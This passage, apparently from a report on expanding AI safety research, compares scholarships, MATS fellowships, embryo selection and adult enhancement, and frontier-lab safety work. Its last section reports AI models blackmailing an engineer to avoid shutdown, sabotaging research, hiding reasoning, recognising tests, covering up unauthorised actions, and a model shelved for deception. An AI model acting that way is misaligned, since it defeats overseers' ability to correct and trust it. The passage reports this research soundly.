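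Agarwal and Gaule estimate that closing the gap would raise the contestants' total output by 10 percent in publications and 17 percent in citations. This estimate covers both low- and middle-income countries, although they describe it as the gain from bringing people from low-income countries up to the level of rich ones. For low-income countries alone, the gain in publications is about 4 percent, because only 11 percent of the contestants came from those countries.

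The study cannot show why the gap exists. Some contestants may have trained for the olympiad to get into a good university and had no interest in a career in mathematics. Others may have needed a better-paid job or had no good department nearby. If those who left mathematics were doing equally valuable work elsewhere, a scholarship that brought them back would achieve little. But Agarwal and Gaule searched for the current jobs of the 2,272 medallists and did not find those from poorer countries more often than those from richer ones in other academic fields or in visible positions in industry.

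Someone who receives a scholarship can also displace somebody else. Borjas and Doran found that when talented Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after 1991, they crowded out some American mathematicians. Mathematics may still have gained if the newcomers were better, but counting the newcomers would overstate any gain.

The olympiad figures probably understate the waste of talent, because every contestant had already been identified as talented. High-income countries have about 15 percent of the world's people but won 64 percent of the gold medals. Within the United States, Bell and colleagues found that children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-median incomes. Children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely to become inventors as those born in Alabama.

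Money may not be the main reason for such gaps. In *Parental Education and Invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues used data on 1.45 million people in Finland, where incomes are relatively equal. They found that most of the link between parents' income and a child's chance of becoming an inventor disappeared once they accounted for parents' education. They also found that a parent's master's degree made the child more likely to invent, a return on university places that takes a generation to arrive.

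### When governments open up technical education

A government that cannot identify exceptional teenagers can offer technical training more widely and hope to reach them. Finland expanded its technical training by founding three technical universities. In *Education and Invention*, Toivanen and Väänänen (2016) measured the effect by comparing people who grew up near a technical university, who are more likely to attend one, with people who grew up farther away. Their method assumes that distance affects inventing only through education. They found that a master's degree in engineering made people more likely to patent, and calculated that the three universities together had raised the number of US patents by Finnish inventors by 20 percent.

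Before 1961, pupils at Italy's industrial high schools learned applied science but could not go on to study science or engineering at university. A new law then let them enroll in these degrees, at first in limited numbers and from 1965 without restriction. In *Scientific Education and Innovation*, Bianchi and Giorcelli (2017) matched patents to the school, university and employment records of 46,473 people who finished high school in Milan between 1958 and 1973. They compared the industrial pupils with pupils from academic schools, who had always been able to take these degrees.

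Industrial pupils with marks in the top quarter became 43 to 58 percent less likely to patent if they took a science or engineering degree. Before the reform, similar pupils had mostly worked as skilled technicians in manufacturing, where patents are common. The degree let them become self-employed engineers or public servants, who seldom patent. Weaker pupils with the same degrees mostly stayed in industry, rose to management and patented more.

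The loss may have been less serious than it sounds. When Bianchi and Giorcelli counted only inventors with a US patent, the decline among the best pupils was not statistically significant. A US patent was expensive for an Italian to obtain, which suggests a more valuable invention. In the published version, Bianchi and Giorcelli (2020) put more weight on the benefits. Degrees changed the kinds of things people invented and helped some reach senior positions where they were more involved in innovation.

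The Italian pupils used their training to get the jobs they wanted, which were not always the jobs the government intended. A funder who pays to teach machine learning faces the same risk, because the skills of a good safety researcher are also valuable to a company trying to build more powerful models.

### Training safety researchers in months

Much of the money for training in AI safety goes to people who already have degrees. They spend a few months on a fellowship, working on a research project under an experienced mentor. The best-documented programme is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or online. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, fellows get $15,000 to live on and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, travel and a research manager.

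Such programmes are large compared with the field they supply. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had 600 full-time-equivalent workers that year and non-technical work such as policy had 500, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. A single MATS cohort of about 120 fellows is a fifth the size of the 2025 technical field, although the estimate probably misses many university researchers who study safety alongside other subjects.

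There is no shortage of applicants. In an analysis of its own admissions, MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026. Mentors ranked the roughly 600 who reached the final stage. MATS offered places to about 120 and put 63 more on a waiting list, so it could apparently have grown by half without taking anyone its mentors thought unsuitable.

More places would require money and mentors. Stipends and computing for another 63 fellows would cost $1.7 million, plus housing and staff, a modest sum for a large foundation. Mentors may be harder to find. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and a good mentor is usually somebody whose own research is valuable.

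Mentors gave four successive MATS cohorts almost the same average rating, between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, even though MATS changed how it chose fellows. MATS concludes that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection method does. Picking the best applicants is also hard. Across three cohorts, the information in applications explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did in the program, though any test looks less useful when it is judged only on people who have already passed a demanding selection. Scholarships and talent searches could help in the long run by adding more exceptional people to the pool.

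### Where the fellows go

MATS says about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10 percent have co-founded AI safety startups. In a recruitment notice, it gives the same percentages only for people who finished before 2025. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, a third of them from MATS, and also put the share working in AI safety at about 80 percent. He had no formal definition of safety work and warns that the figure is only rough. His sample leaves out anyone who does not mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field may be less likely to mention it.

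When a reader asked how many fellows had gone to frontier AI companies, Clay estimated 4.5 percent, or about 30 people, not counting those on the companies' safety teams. One can take this as good news, because few fellows have taken jobs that might speed up AI, and some of the 30 may work on security or policy rather than on making models more powerful. Those on the safety teams can also study models that outsiders cannot.

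A more critical reader would include the safety teams, because some safety research is also capabilities research. On this view, programmes funded to reduce the danger from AI are training staff for the companies that create it. Clay doesn't say how many fellows have joined those companies' safety teams.

Comparing 4.5 percent with 80 percent can also mislead, because it ignores what fellows would have done without the programme. Suppose that of every 100 fellows, 80 go into safety and 5 into capabilities research, a ratio of 16 to 1. If 65 of the 80 would have worked on safety anyway, and none of the 5 would otherwise have joined an AI company, the programme has added 15 safety researchers and 5 capabilities researchers, a ratio of 3 to 1. The ratio could also be better than 16 to 1 if the fellowship drew people away from capabilities research.

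### Whether they would have done it anyway

These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Fellowships choose people who already have research experience and want to work on safety, and many of them might have entered the field without help. Clay lists this as the hardest open question about his data. He notes that only 12 percent of the fellows had done another safety fellowship beforehand, which suggests that the programmes bring in many newcomers, though some of these may already have been planning a career in safety for years.

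In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey, one former participant said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without MATS. Another thought that the research behind a group called Timaeus would probably have happened anyway, but more than a year later.

In a later survey, from 2025, MATS asked 123 alumni how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was improved skills, given by 32 people, while 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills increase the amount of good research that people can do, but a better CV may only decide which of two qualified candidates gets a job, which helps the alumnus without benefiting the field. MATS treats the results as an upper limit on the programme's impact because the survey attracted mostly engaged and successful alumni.

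A better test would follow the birthday studies and compare applicants who just missed a place at MATS with those who just got one. The two groups should be very similar, so any later difference between them would be mostly due to the programme. With over 60 people on the waiting list in a single summer, a few cohorts would provide a reasonable sample. Without such a comparison, the 80 percent who work in safety are only an upper limit on the number MATS brought into the field, and the true number could be much lower.

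## Biomedical enhancement: how much it could add, and when

Biomedical enhancement might make people much more capable, whereas scholarships and fellowships mainly move capable people into safety research. One form already on sale is embryo selection, which doesn't alter any DNA. A couple having in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory reads the DNA in a few cells from each embryo, a company turns the results into polygenic scores, and the parents choose which embryo the clinic will transfer to the womb.

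### The expected gain from choosing an embryo

How much the child gains depends on how well the score predicts IQ and how many embryos the parents can choose from. If the score explains a share R² of the variance in IQ, predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 15 × √R² across the population. Embryos from one couple differ less than unrelated people because they inherit their genes from the same two parents. Only half of the score's variance lies within families, so the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 15 × √(R²/2).

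The highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, i(n) standard deviations above the mean. Therefore:

expected gain = i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

With ten embryos, i(n) is 1.54. If R² is 0.10:

1.54 × 15 × √0.05 ≈ 5.2

If the clinic chose the couple's top-scoring embryo, the child's IQ would be about 5 points higher, on average, than if it chose among their embryos without looking at the scores.

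Because of the square root, a score has to explain four times as much variance to double the gain. Extra embryos help even more slowly:

| Embryos | i(n) | Gain with R² = 0.10 | Gain if the score is 70 percent as strong within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.4 | 5.9 |

The 70 percent is only an illustration, but scores do usually predict less well among siblings than among strangers. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that a score partly reflects people's ancestry and the kind of home their parents provide. Siblings share both, so that part of the score's predictive power doesn't help in choosing between them.

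Few couples have ten embryos. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) gives five as the typical number of viable embryos from one IVF cycle. The number falls with age, since about 35 percent of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, and 60 percent when she is 40. Some of the rest won't lead to a birth. Suppose a couple has five embryos, each with a 60 percent chance of becoming a baby, and tries them in order of score, highest first, until one succeeds. The expected gain falls from 3.9 points to 2.6, and to under 2 if the score is only 70 percent as strong within families.

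Individual children will also vary widely around the average. Karavani and colleagues give the example of average parents with ten embryos and a score that explains 15 percent of the variance in IQ. The chosen child has an expected IQ of 106, but 95 percent of outcomes fall between 88 and 125, and there is about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100. They also looked at 28 large families with grown children, using a score for height, which is easier to predict than IQ. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the siblings' average in five.

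### Why the published estimates differ

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the best-known early estimate in their 2014 paper *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, they simulated ten million couples and found that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points between siblings and a test that could rank embryos perfectly on the genetic part of IQ. These assumptions are equivalent to an R² of 0.50 in the formula above, so the result is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for any existing score.

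Karavani and colleagues used a real score that explained 4.3 percent of the variance. They simulated embryos from the genomes of 919 young Greek men, paired at random, and found an average gain of about 3 points from ten embryos and 2.5 from five. They expected genetic studies of about ten million people to raise the gain from ten embryos to about 7 points.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev reached similar conclusions in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. He put the gain from ten embryos at about 3.5 points with the scores then available. He put the ceiling at 6 points, which is what a perfect score built from common genetic variants would add. A large study of siblings had found that those variants explain about 14 percent of the variance in IQ within families. For comparison, if one person takes an IQ test twice, a month apart, the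 two results differ by 8 points on average.

Companies began to sell IQ predictions for embryos in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how the New York firm Nucleus Genomics started with data from an older company, Genomic Prediction, which tested embryos only for health risks. A rival, Herasight, followed within weeks and claimed that using its predictor could add 6 to 9 IQ points. Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence*, an article favourable to Herasight, reports that the company's score explains 16 percent of the variance and works almost 90 percent as well within families as between them. With ten embryos, the formula gives a gain of 6.5 points, or 5.9 after adjusting for the weaker prediction within families. A gain of 9 points would require more than 35 embryos.

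In November 2026, news outlets reported that Nucleus could find a 14-point IQ gap between embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* traces the figure to a technical document that Nucleus published in September. The expected difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos is 14.3 points. With five embryos, it is 10.8 points. The highest-scoring embryo's expected advantage over an average one is half as large, 7.2 points with ten embryos, because a bell curve is symmetric about its mean.

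Gusev had rejected comparisons between the best and worst embryos before Nucleus published its figure. He wrote that the gap has "no correspondence to a real world action", since parents who don't use the scores will not pick the worst embryo on purpose. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, mentions an outside analysis that put the real advantage over an average embryo closer to 5 points.

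| Estimate | Share of IQ variance explained | Best of ten over average | Best of five over average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% (implied) | 11.5 | 8.7 |
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 3 | 2.5 |
| Gusev, scores then available | 4.9% | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Gusev, ceiling | 14% | 6 | 4.6 |
| Herasight's score, by the formula | 16% | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Nucleus | 19% | 7.2 | 5.4 |

(The formula also supplies the figures for five embryos in the rows for Shulman and Bostrom, Gusev and Herasight.)

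An R² of 0.19 does give a gain of about 7 points with ten embryos, as Nucleus calculates. The company tested its model on about 40,000 siblings, so its figure already allows for weaker prediction within families. But an R² of 0.19 is higher than Gusev thought possible, and Karavani and colleagues expected a 7-point gain only from studies of ten million people. Nucleus says it trained its model on data from more than a million. The model may include rarer variants that older studies missed, or Nucleus and its critics may adjust differently for errors in the IQ tests. The model may also be less accurate than the company believes. Independent researchers could check by testing it on siblings whose data Nucleus has never used.

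In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a US industry body, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It found that the company had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already advised doctors in December 2025 not to offer polygenic screening as a clinical service. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes the method as experimental and notes that most of the evidence comes from models. No company has followed selected embryos to adulthood, because the oldest children would still be very young.

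### What embryo selection would cost per exceptional person

Even 7 points is far from strong augmentation, but a small gain for many children adds people at the top of the range, as removing lead does. If a million children with an average IQ of 100 each gained 5 points, the number above 145 would rise from about 1,350 to about 3,830. Nucleus charges about $6,000, excluding the cost of IVF, which works out to about $2.4 million for each additional person above 145.

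The children of couples who choose IVF and pay for genetic scores would probably have had above-average IQs anyway. If their average would have been 115, with the same spread, the cost falls to about $240,000. Both figures are much higher than the speculative estimate of $3,000 for removing lead. The parents also pay the company themselves, so a funder who wanted more of these children might only have to subsidise better scores or cheaper IVF.

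Few children would be affected at first, because only about 2 in 100 American babies are born through IVF. If all their parents used selection and each child gained 5 points, the average for that year's births would rise by a tenth of a point. Outside the United States, the law is often a bigger obstacle than the price. Karavani and colleagues report that much of Europe allows embryo testing only when there is a high risk of serious illness, and that Israel and China do not permit selection for traits.

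### Repeating selection in the laboratory

Selection could add far more if researchers repeated it over several generations without waiting for children to grow up. *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with first describing the idea in its present form in 2009. A laboratory would:

1. test a set of embryos and keep those with the best scores;
2. take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within about six months;
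3. combine eggs and sperm from different embryos to make new ones;
4. repeat the process until the genetic changes were large.

If each round added 5 points, a laboratory would need six rounds to gain 30 points and ten to gain 50, which would take three to five years. In practice the gains would shrink as the embryos became more alike. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that the laboratory would need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them. Some parents would find that unacceptable.

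Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wrote *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, describes other ways to reach the same genome. Laboratories might select among cells as they divide to form eggs or sperm, assemble an embryo from the best available chromosomes, or edit many genes in a stem cell. He starts from an existing score that explains 12 percent of the variance in IQ. If a laboratory could make a cell whose score was 10 standard deviations above the average, he expects a gain in IQ of about a third as many standard deviations:

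10 × √(1/9) ≈ 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points

He thinks selecting among dividing cells could reach this score in a few months for very roughly $100,000, once biologists can make the cells divide this way in culture.

This calculation extends a relationship that holds within the normal range to scores far beyond those of any living person. Genes that each add a little in an ordinary genome might add less, or cause harm, when thousands of them change together. The calculation also assumes that the score works at full strength. At 70 percent strength, and with the full 12 percent of variance, the gain would be about 36 points. That would still count as strong augmentation, so the forecast doesn't depend on perfect prediction, though the score must reflect what genes cause and not just what they correlate with.

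The main missing step is turning an altered or selected cell into one that can become a healthy baby. DNA carries chemical marks (the epigenome) that control which genes are active. The body resets these marks as it makes eggs and sperm, and an embryo with the wrong marks may not develop properly. Benson-Tilsen considers setting the marks correctly the main bottleneck. Biologists have bred healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but Karavani and colleagues judged in 2019 that the method was not close to use in human reproduction.

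### Editing embryos

Editing could in principle avoid the limits of selection, since parents would not be limited to the variants they carry. *Embryo editing*, an online analysis, uses a 2015 study of intelligence to estimate that changing the 15 most influential variants would add 6.35 points, and changing the next 15 would bring the total to about 14. An average embryo already has the better version of many of these variants, so it would need fewer edits and gain less.

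Those estimates are probably too high. Studies of this kind often find a variant that is only near the one causing the effect, and changing that neighbour alone would do nothing. The variants with the largest estimated effects also tend to show smaller effects in the next study, because they ranked highest partly by luck.

A scientist has already edited human embryos with CRISPR, the most widely used gene-editing tool, and children were born from them. He changed only one gene, though, and strong augmentation would require hundreds of accurate changes without damage elsewhere. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which has a commercial interest in embryo selection, told SynBioBeta that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away" (*Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*).

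With all of these methods, it also takes 20 to 25 years before a newborn can start doing research. More money can bring the first birth forward but cannot shorten this delay. Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic work on embryos will be almost useless for AI safety if machines that can outthink people arrive within 15 years.

### Drugs, stimulation and implants for adults

Enhancing adults would avoid that delay, and some methods are cheap and available now. Stimulants such as modafinil and methylphenidate can help people stay awake or concentrate. Researchers usually test volunteers' attention or memory a few hours after a dose, so the results are hard to compare with a lasting gain in IQ. If a drug improved general reasoning by 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect, it would add 3 IQ points until it wore off.

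A few points may still be useful to a tired researcher who has to finish an experiment. But Benson-Tilsen dismisses drugs, brain training and better sleep as routes to strong augmentation, because they help people work closer to their best without raising that best much. He thinks the same is probably true of magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head sends pulses into the brain. It might remove an inhibition or disturb an unhelpful pattern of activity, but people already have occasional days of peak performance without it. These are his judgements, not trial results.

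Brain implants could change more, since they add connections that the brain doesn't have. Surgeons have mainly used them to restore lost abilities such as movement or speech, and success at that does not show that a healthy person would think better with one. Benson-Tilsen estimates that present implants have fewer than 10,000 connections, while a major effect on problem solving would need over a million, and electrodes now kill more neurons than they record. Nobody knows, either, what a computer should send back to the brain to improve its reasoning.

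He therefore prefers implants that connect brain tissue to brain tissue, because neurons already organise themselves around useful signals. An implant could link distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people, and might require only thousands of connections. But it isn't clear that two linked people would solve a hard philosophical problem better than two people talking.

Among methods for adults, editing the genes of brain cells has the largest claimed effect. A virus or tiny particle would carry an editing tool into the brain, where it would change the same variants that embryo editing would target. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. This is also a guess based on biology rather than a measurement. Many cells would not receive the edits, the tools can damage DNA, and some of the relevant genes have their effect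 before adulthood.

### Would adult methods arrive sooner?

Benson-Tilsen does not think it obvious that they would, although he says he would probably join an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project if one existed. He favours genetic work on embryos and has written in support of funding it, so he is not neutral.

His main argument is that adult treatments lack the kind of evidence available for genes. Billions of living people differ in their genes, and researchers can already see which variants go with higher intelligence. To test an adult treatment, a team would have to treat volunteers and wait perhaps a year for each result. It would also need IQ tests that people could take repeatedly without improving through practice. The team could check a treatment's safety in animals, but would learn little about its effect on human reasoning that way. After each failure, the team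 would have to develop a new treatment, and he expects a series of such experiments to take decades.

Adult brains are also harder to change. They have lost many of the long connections formed in childhood, and the remaining structures are less flexible. The skull and the blood-brain barrier keep out most treatments. Even if a treatment worked, the person might need years to develop new ways of thinking. Genetic work on embryos can use funding and methods from fertility medicine and disease prevention, while adult enhancement has few customers.

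Much of the case for adult methods comes from the length of childhood. If genetic work on embryos needs g years of research, its first researchers will be ready after about g + 20 years. An adult method that takes a years is faster whenever:

a < g + 20

If the stem-cell problem takes ten years to solve, adult methods would have 30 years to catch up. Even if Benson-Tilsen is right that adult research is slow, he could be wrong that it is slower than the stem-cell route.

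Enhancement that works in adults could also be offered directly to people who have already shown that they can do important research, and a safety programme might need only a few hundred of them. Children born through a genetic programme would choose their own careers, and nobody could know in advance how many would work on AI, or whether they would work on making it safer or more capable. Benson-Tilsen's evidence from existing people is weakest for the genomes he proposes, because no living person has one as extreme. A cautious laboratory might wait to see how the first children developed before creating many more, which could add another decade.

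He would reply that an adult method with no clear route to success may never arrive. Biologists can name the missing step between a stem cell and a healthy embryo, but nobody can yet say which change to an adult brain would add 30 points. A funder with a small budget could reasonably pay for experiments to test whether a large effect in adults is possible before choosing between the two approaches.

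### Eugenics and unequal access

Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Its founder, Francis Galton, wanted to breed people for intelligence, and governments later used his ideas to justify forced sterilisation. Critics see embryo selection as a return to eugenics. Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies* reports that the behavioural geneticist Eric Turkheimer has called Nucleus and its competitors "new eugenics companies".

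Defenders answer that the harm came from coercion, and that parents who choose an embryo don't force anything on anyone else. Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, says "best" in the company's slogan "Have your best baby" refers to reducing disease risk. The philosopher Julian Savulescu goes further, arguing that parents have a moral obligation to select the child with the best prospects. Many people seem open to embryo selection. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61 percent of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

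But parents can be under pressure without a law. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that companies such as Herasight push parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. The objection is also stronger against a safety programme than against a private couple, because a funder who wants to produce thousands of exceptional minds has a goal for the population, which is closer to Galton's aim. It would help if the funder paid only for research and left every decision about a child to the parents.

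The price could also widen inequality, because wealthy families could buy a biological advantage for their children, who might then earn more and buy a larger one for theirs. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) compare the prospect with the film *Gattaca*, in which society is divided into genetic haves and have-nots. Ancestry is another barrier, since scores built mainly from people of European ancestry predict considerably less well for everyone else.

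Embryo selection currently gives children only a small advantage, and rich parents already give theirs better schools and more stable homes. Governments could pay for selection, as they pay for schools, and could fund genetic studies of neglected populations. If repeated selection ever works, Shulman and Bostrom note that a laboratory could spread its fixed costs across many children. The worry is that, until then, very few people might have a 50-point advantage.

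### Consent and side effects

Unlike a volunteer for a brain implant, an embryo cannot weigh the risks and refuse. Benson-Tilsen counts this against his own preferred method, but replies that the same technology could make the child unusually healthy and sane. Nobody consents to the genes they are born with in any case. Parents who select another embryo have a different child, who would not otherwise have existed and so can hardly complain of being made worse off, whereas editing changes an embryo that might have been born unaltered, so a person harmed by an editing mistake has a much stronger complaint. A child conceived to help solve a global problem might also feel obliged to do so, even if formally free to choose.

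The risk of mistakes is serious because the same genes affect many traits. Gusev cites a genetic correlation of 0.21 between IQ and autism, and of −0.25 between IQ and conscientiousness. In one of his examples, parents who choose among ten embryos for educational success raise the child's risk of bipolar disorder by a factor of about 1.4, for example from 1 percent to 1.4 percent. Animal breeders have had worse results. Selection for growth and milk has left many chickens and dairy cattle with serious health problems.

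Herasight says harmful trade-offs are rare, according to SynBioBeta. Higher IQ is associated with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders, as Karavani and colleagues acknowledge. Parents can also look at several scores and reject an embryo with a high risk of illness. But selecting equally on four unrelated traits halves the gain in each, so an expected gain of 5 IQ points would become 2.5.

Side effects that are tolerable in embryo selection could become dangerous in strong augmentation. The best of ten embryos has a genetic score for IQ about 1.1 standard deviations above its family's average. If the genetic scores for IQ and autism have a correlation of 0.21, its autism score will be about 0.2 standard deviations above the family average. Raising the IQ score by 10 standard deviations would raise the autism score by about 2, unless the laboratory also selected against autism.

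Benson-Tilsen also gives an evolutionary reason for caution, which he calls Algernon's law. If a simple change could have made people more intelligent without a drawback, it would probably have evolved already, so any easy improvement is likely to have one. He thinks there are ways around this, because some drawbacks no longer matter, such as a brain that needs more food, and others reduce the number of descendants without making anyone's life worse. But researchers would have to find out which drawbacks their changes had, and some might not appear until the children were adults.

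## What frontier AI spending buys in safety

Strong augmentation is probably decades away, whereas safety research on frontier models can give results within months. AI companies have published many such results and explained why they think the companies building the models should do this research.

### The case for working at the frontier

The companies first argue that some dangerous behaviour appears only in the strongest models. A paper from the AI company Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), points out that some failures have no test yet because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to justify one.

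Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of bad behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Researchers could have predicted these changes from weaker models, but they needed the frontier models to measure them.

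Strong models can also recognise tests. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first seemed never to misbehave in Anthropic's tests, because it could tell it was being tested.

The companies also argue that studying such models properly requires direct access. Outsiders usually see only what a model writes, while company staff can examine its activations (the numbers inside the network as it works) and compare versions saved during training. Lindsey's team uses such methods to investigate cases in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions it was not allowed to take. Outsiders can do similar work on models that developers publish in full, but those are usually weaker.

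A developer that cares about safety may also be able to influence laws and the behaviour of other companies. In 2025 Anthropic published a test in which AI models, including its own, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team saying the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". This is evidence that the company tries to influence governments, but not that it has made any law better. A company that sells a frontier model also has a commercial interest in how AI is regulated.

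The last claim is that AI can do alignment research faster than people. Anthropic argues in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), its announcement of Chen and colleagues' paper, that safety research will need automation to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. Fellowships and augmentation would relieve the same shortage, so this claim competes most directly with the case for investing in people.

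### Training a model to behave better

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up the blackmail test, in which an AI that handles a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him.

The researchers traced the problem to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and included no examples of the model using tools such as email. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seemed to fall back on patterns from its initial training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about rogue machines. One clue was that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

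They then trained copies of older Claude models in different ways. These models had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the test, so they could not have read about it. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, on average, in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Extra training | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
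|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists them and explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar situations barely helped, but adding the reasons for that behaviour helped a great deal. The advice in the last row worked equally well with far less text, even though the dilemma was the person's, not the AI's, and the AI had no tools to use.

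That last result is the most valuable because the training looked so different from the test. A model can learn to pass a particular test without becoming safer in general. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the test, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of its behaviour.

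Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, the model misbehaved 19 percent of the time. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits of the constitutional training also persisted through further reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good answers.

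Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they say that aligning superintelligent AI is an unsolved problem.

Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to influence a model by training it on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents changed its answers in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason at length. The choice of documents made little difference in realistic conversations and tasks. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

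These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Kutasov and colleagues, who combined documents with carefully written conversations and used a different model. But Lindsey was describing his own company's work, seven months later, and had little reason to understate its success. Researchers have fixed a known failure and found some useful principles for fixing others, but they have not given companies a dependable way to make a model behave well everywhere.

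### Tests that delay a release

Safety spending can also help a company identify models to hold back. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

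This is good evidence that safety tests can override a commercial plan. But the tests protected the public from a danger the company had created, and a company can keep using a model internally after deciding not to sell it. OpenAI also lost little time, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Other spending makes the models harder to misuse. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal set in February 2026 for the filters that block requests about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had been paying hundreds of outsiders to look for ways around its safeguards, and wanted an internal method that found at least as many. It declared the goal met in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system's results with the outsiders' on its biological weapons filters. Anthropic made this comparison itself, but the system may still be useful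 because it can test every new version of a filter.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents did alignment research on their own. In both, people chose a problem with a numerical score so the agents could tell whether an idea had worked.

Wen and colleagues gave their agents a small-scale version of a problem that people may face with superintelligent AI, that of supervising something more capable than themselves. A weak model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The score is the performance gap recovered:

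(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

If the weak teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the student would reach 80 percent with correct labels but reaches 75 percent when trained on the teacher's labels, the student has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours at a total cost of about $18,000, which Anthropic puts at $22 per agent-hour.

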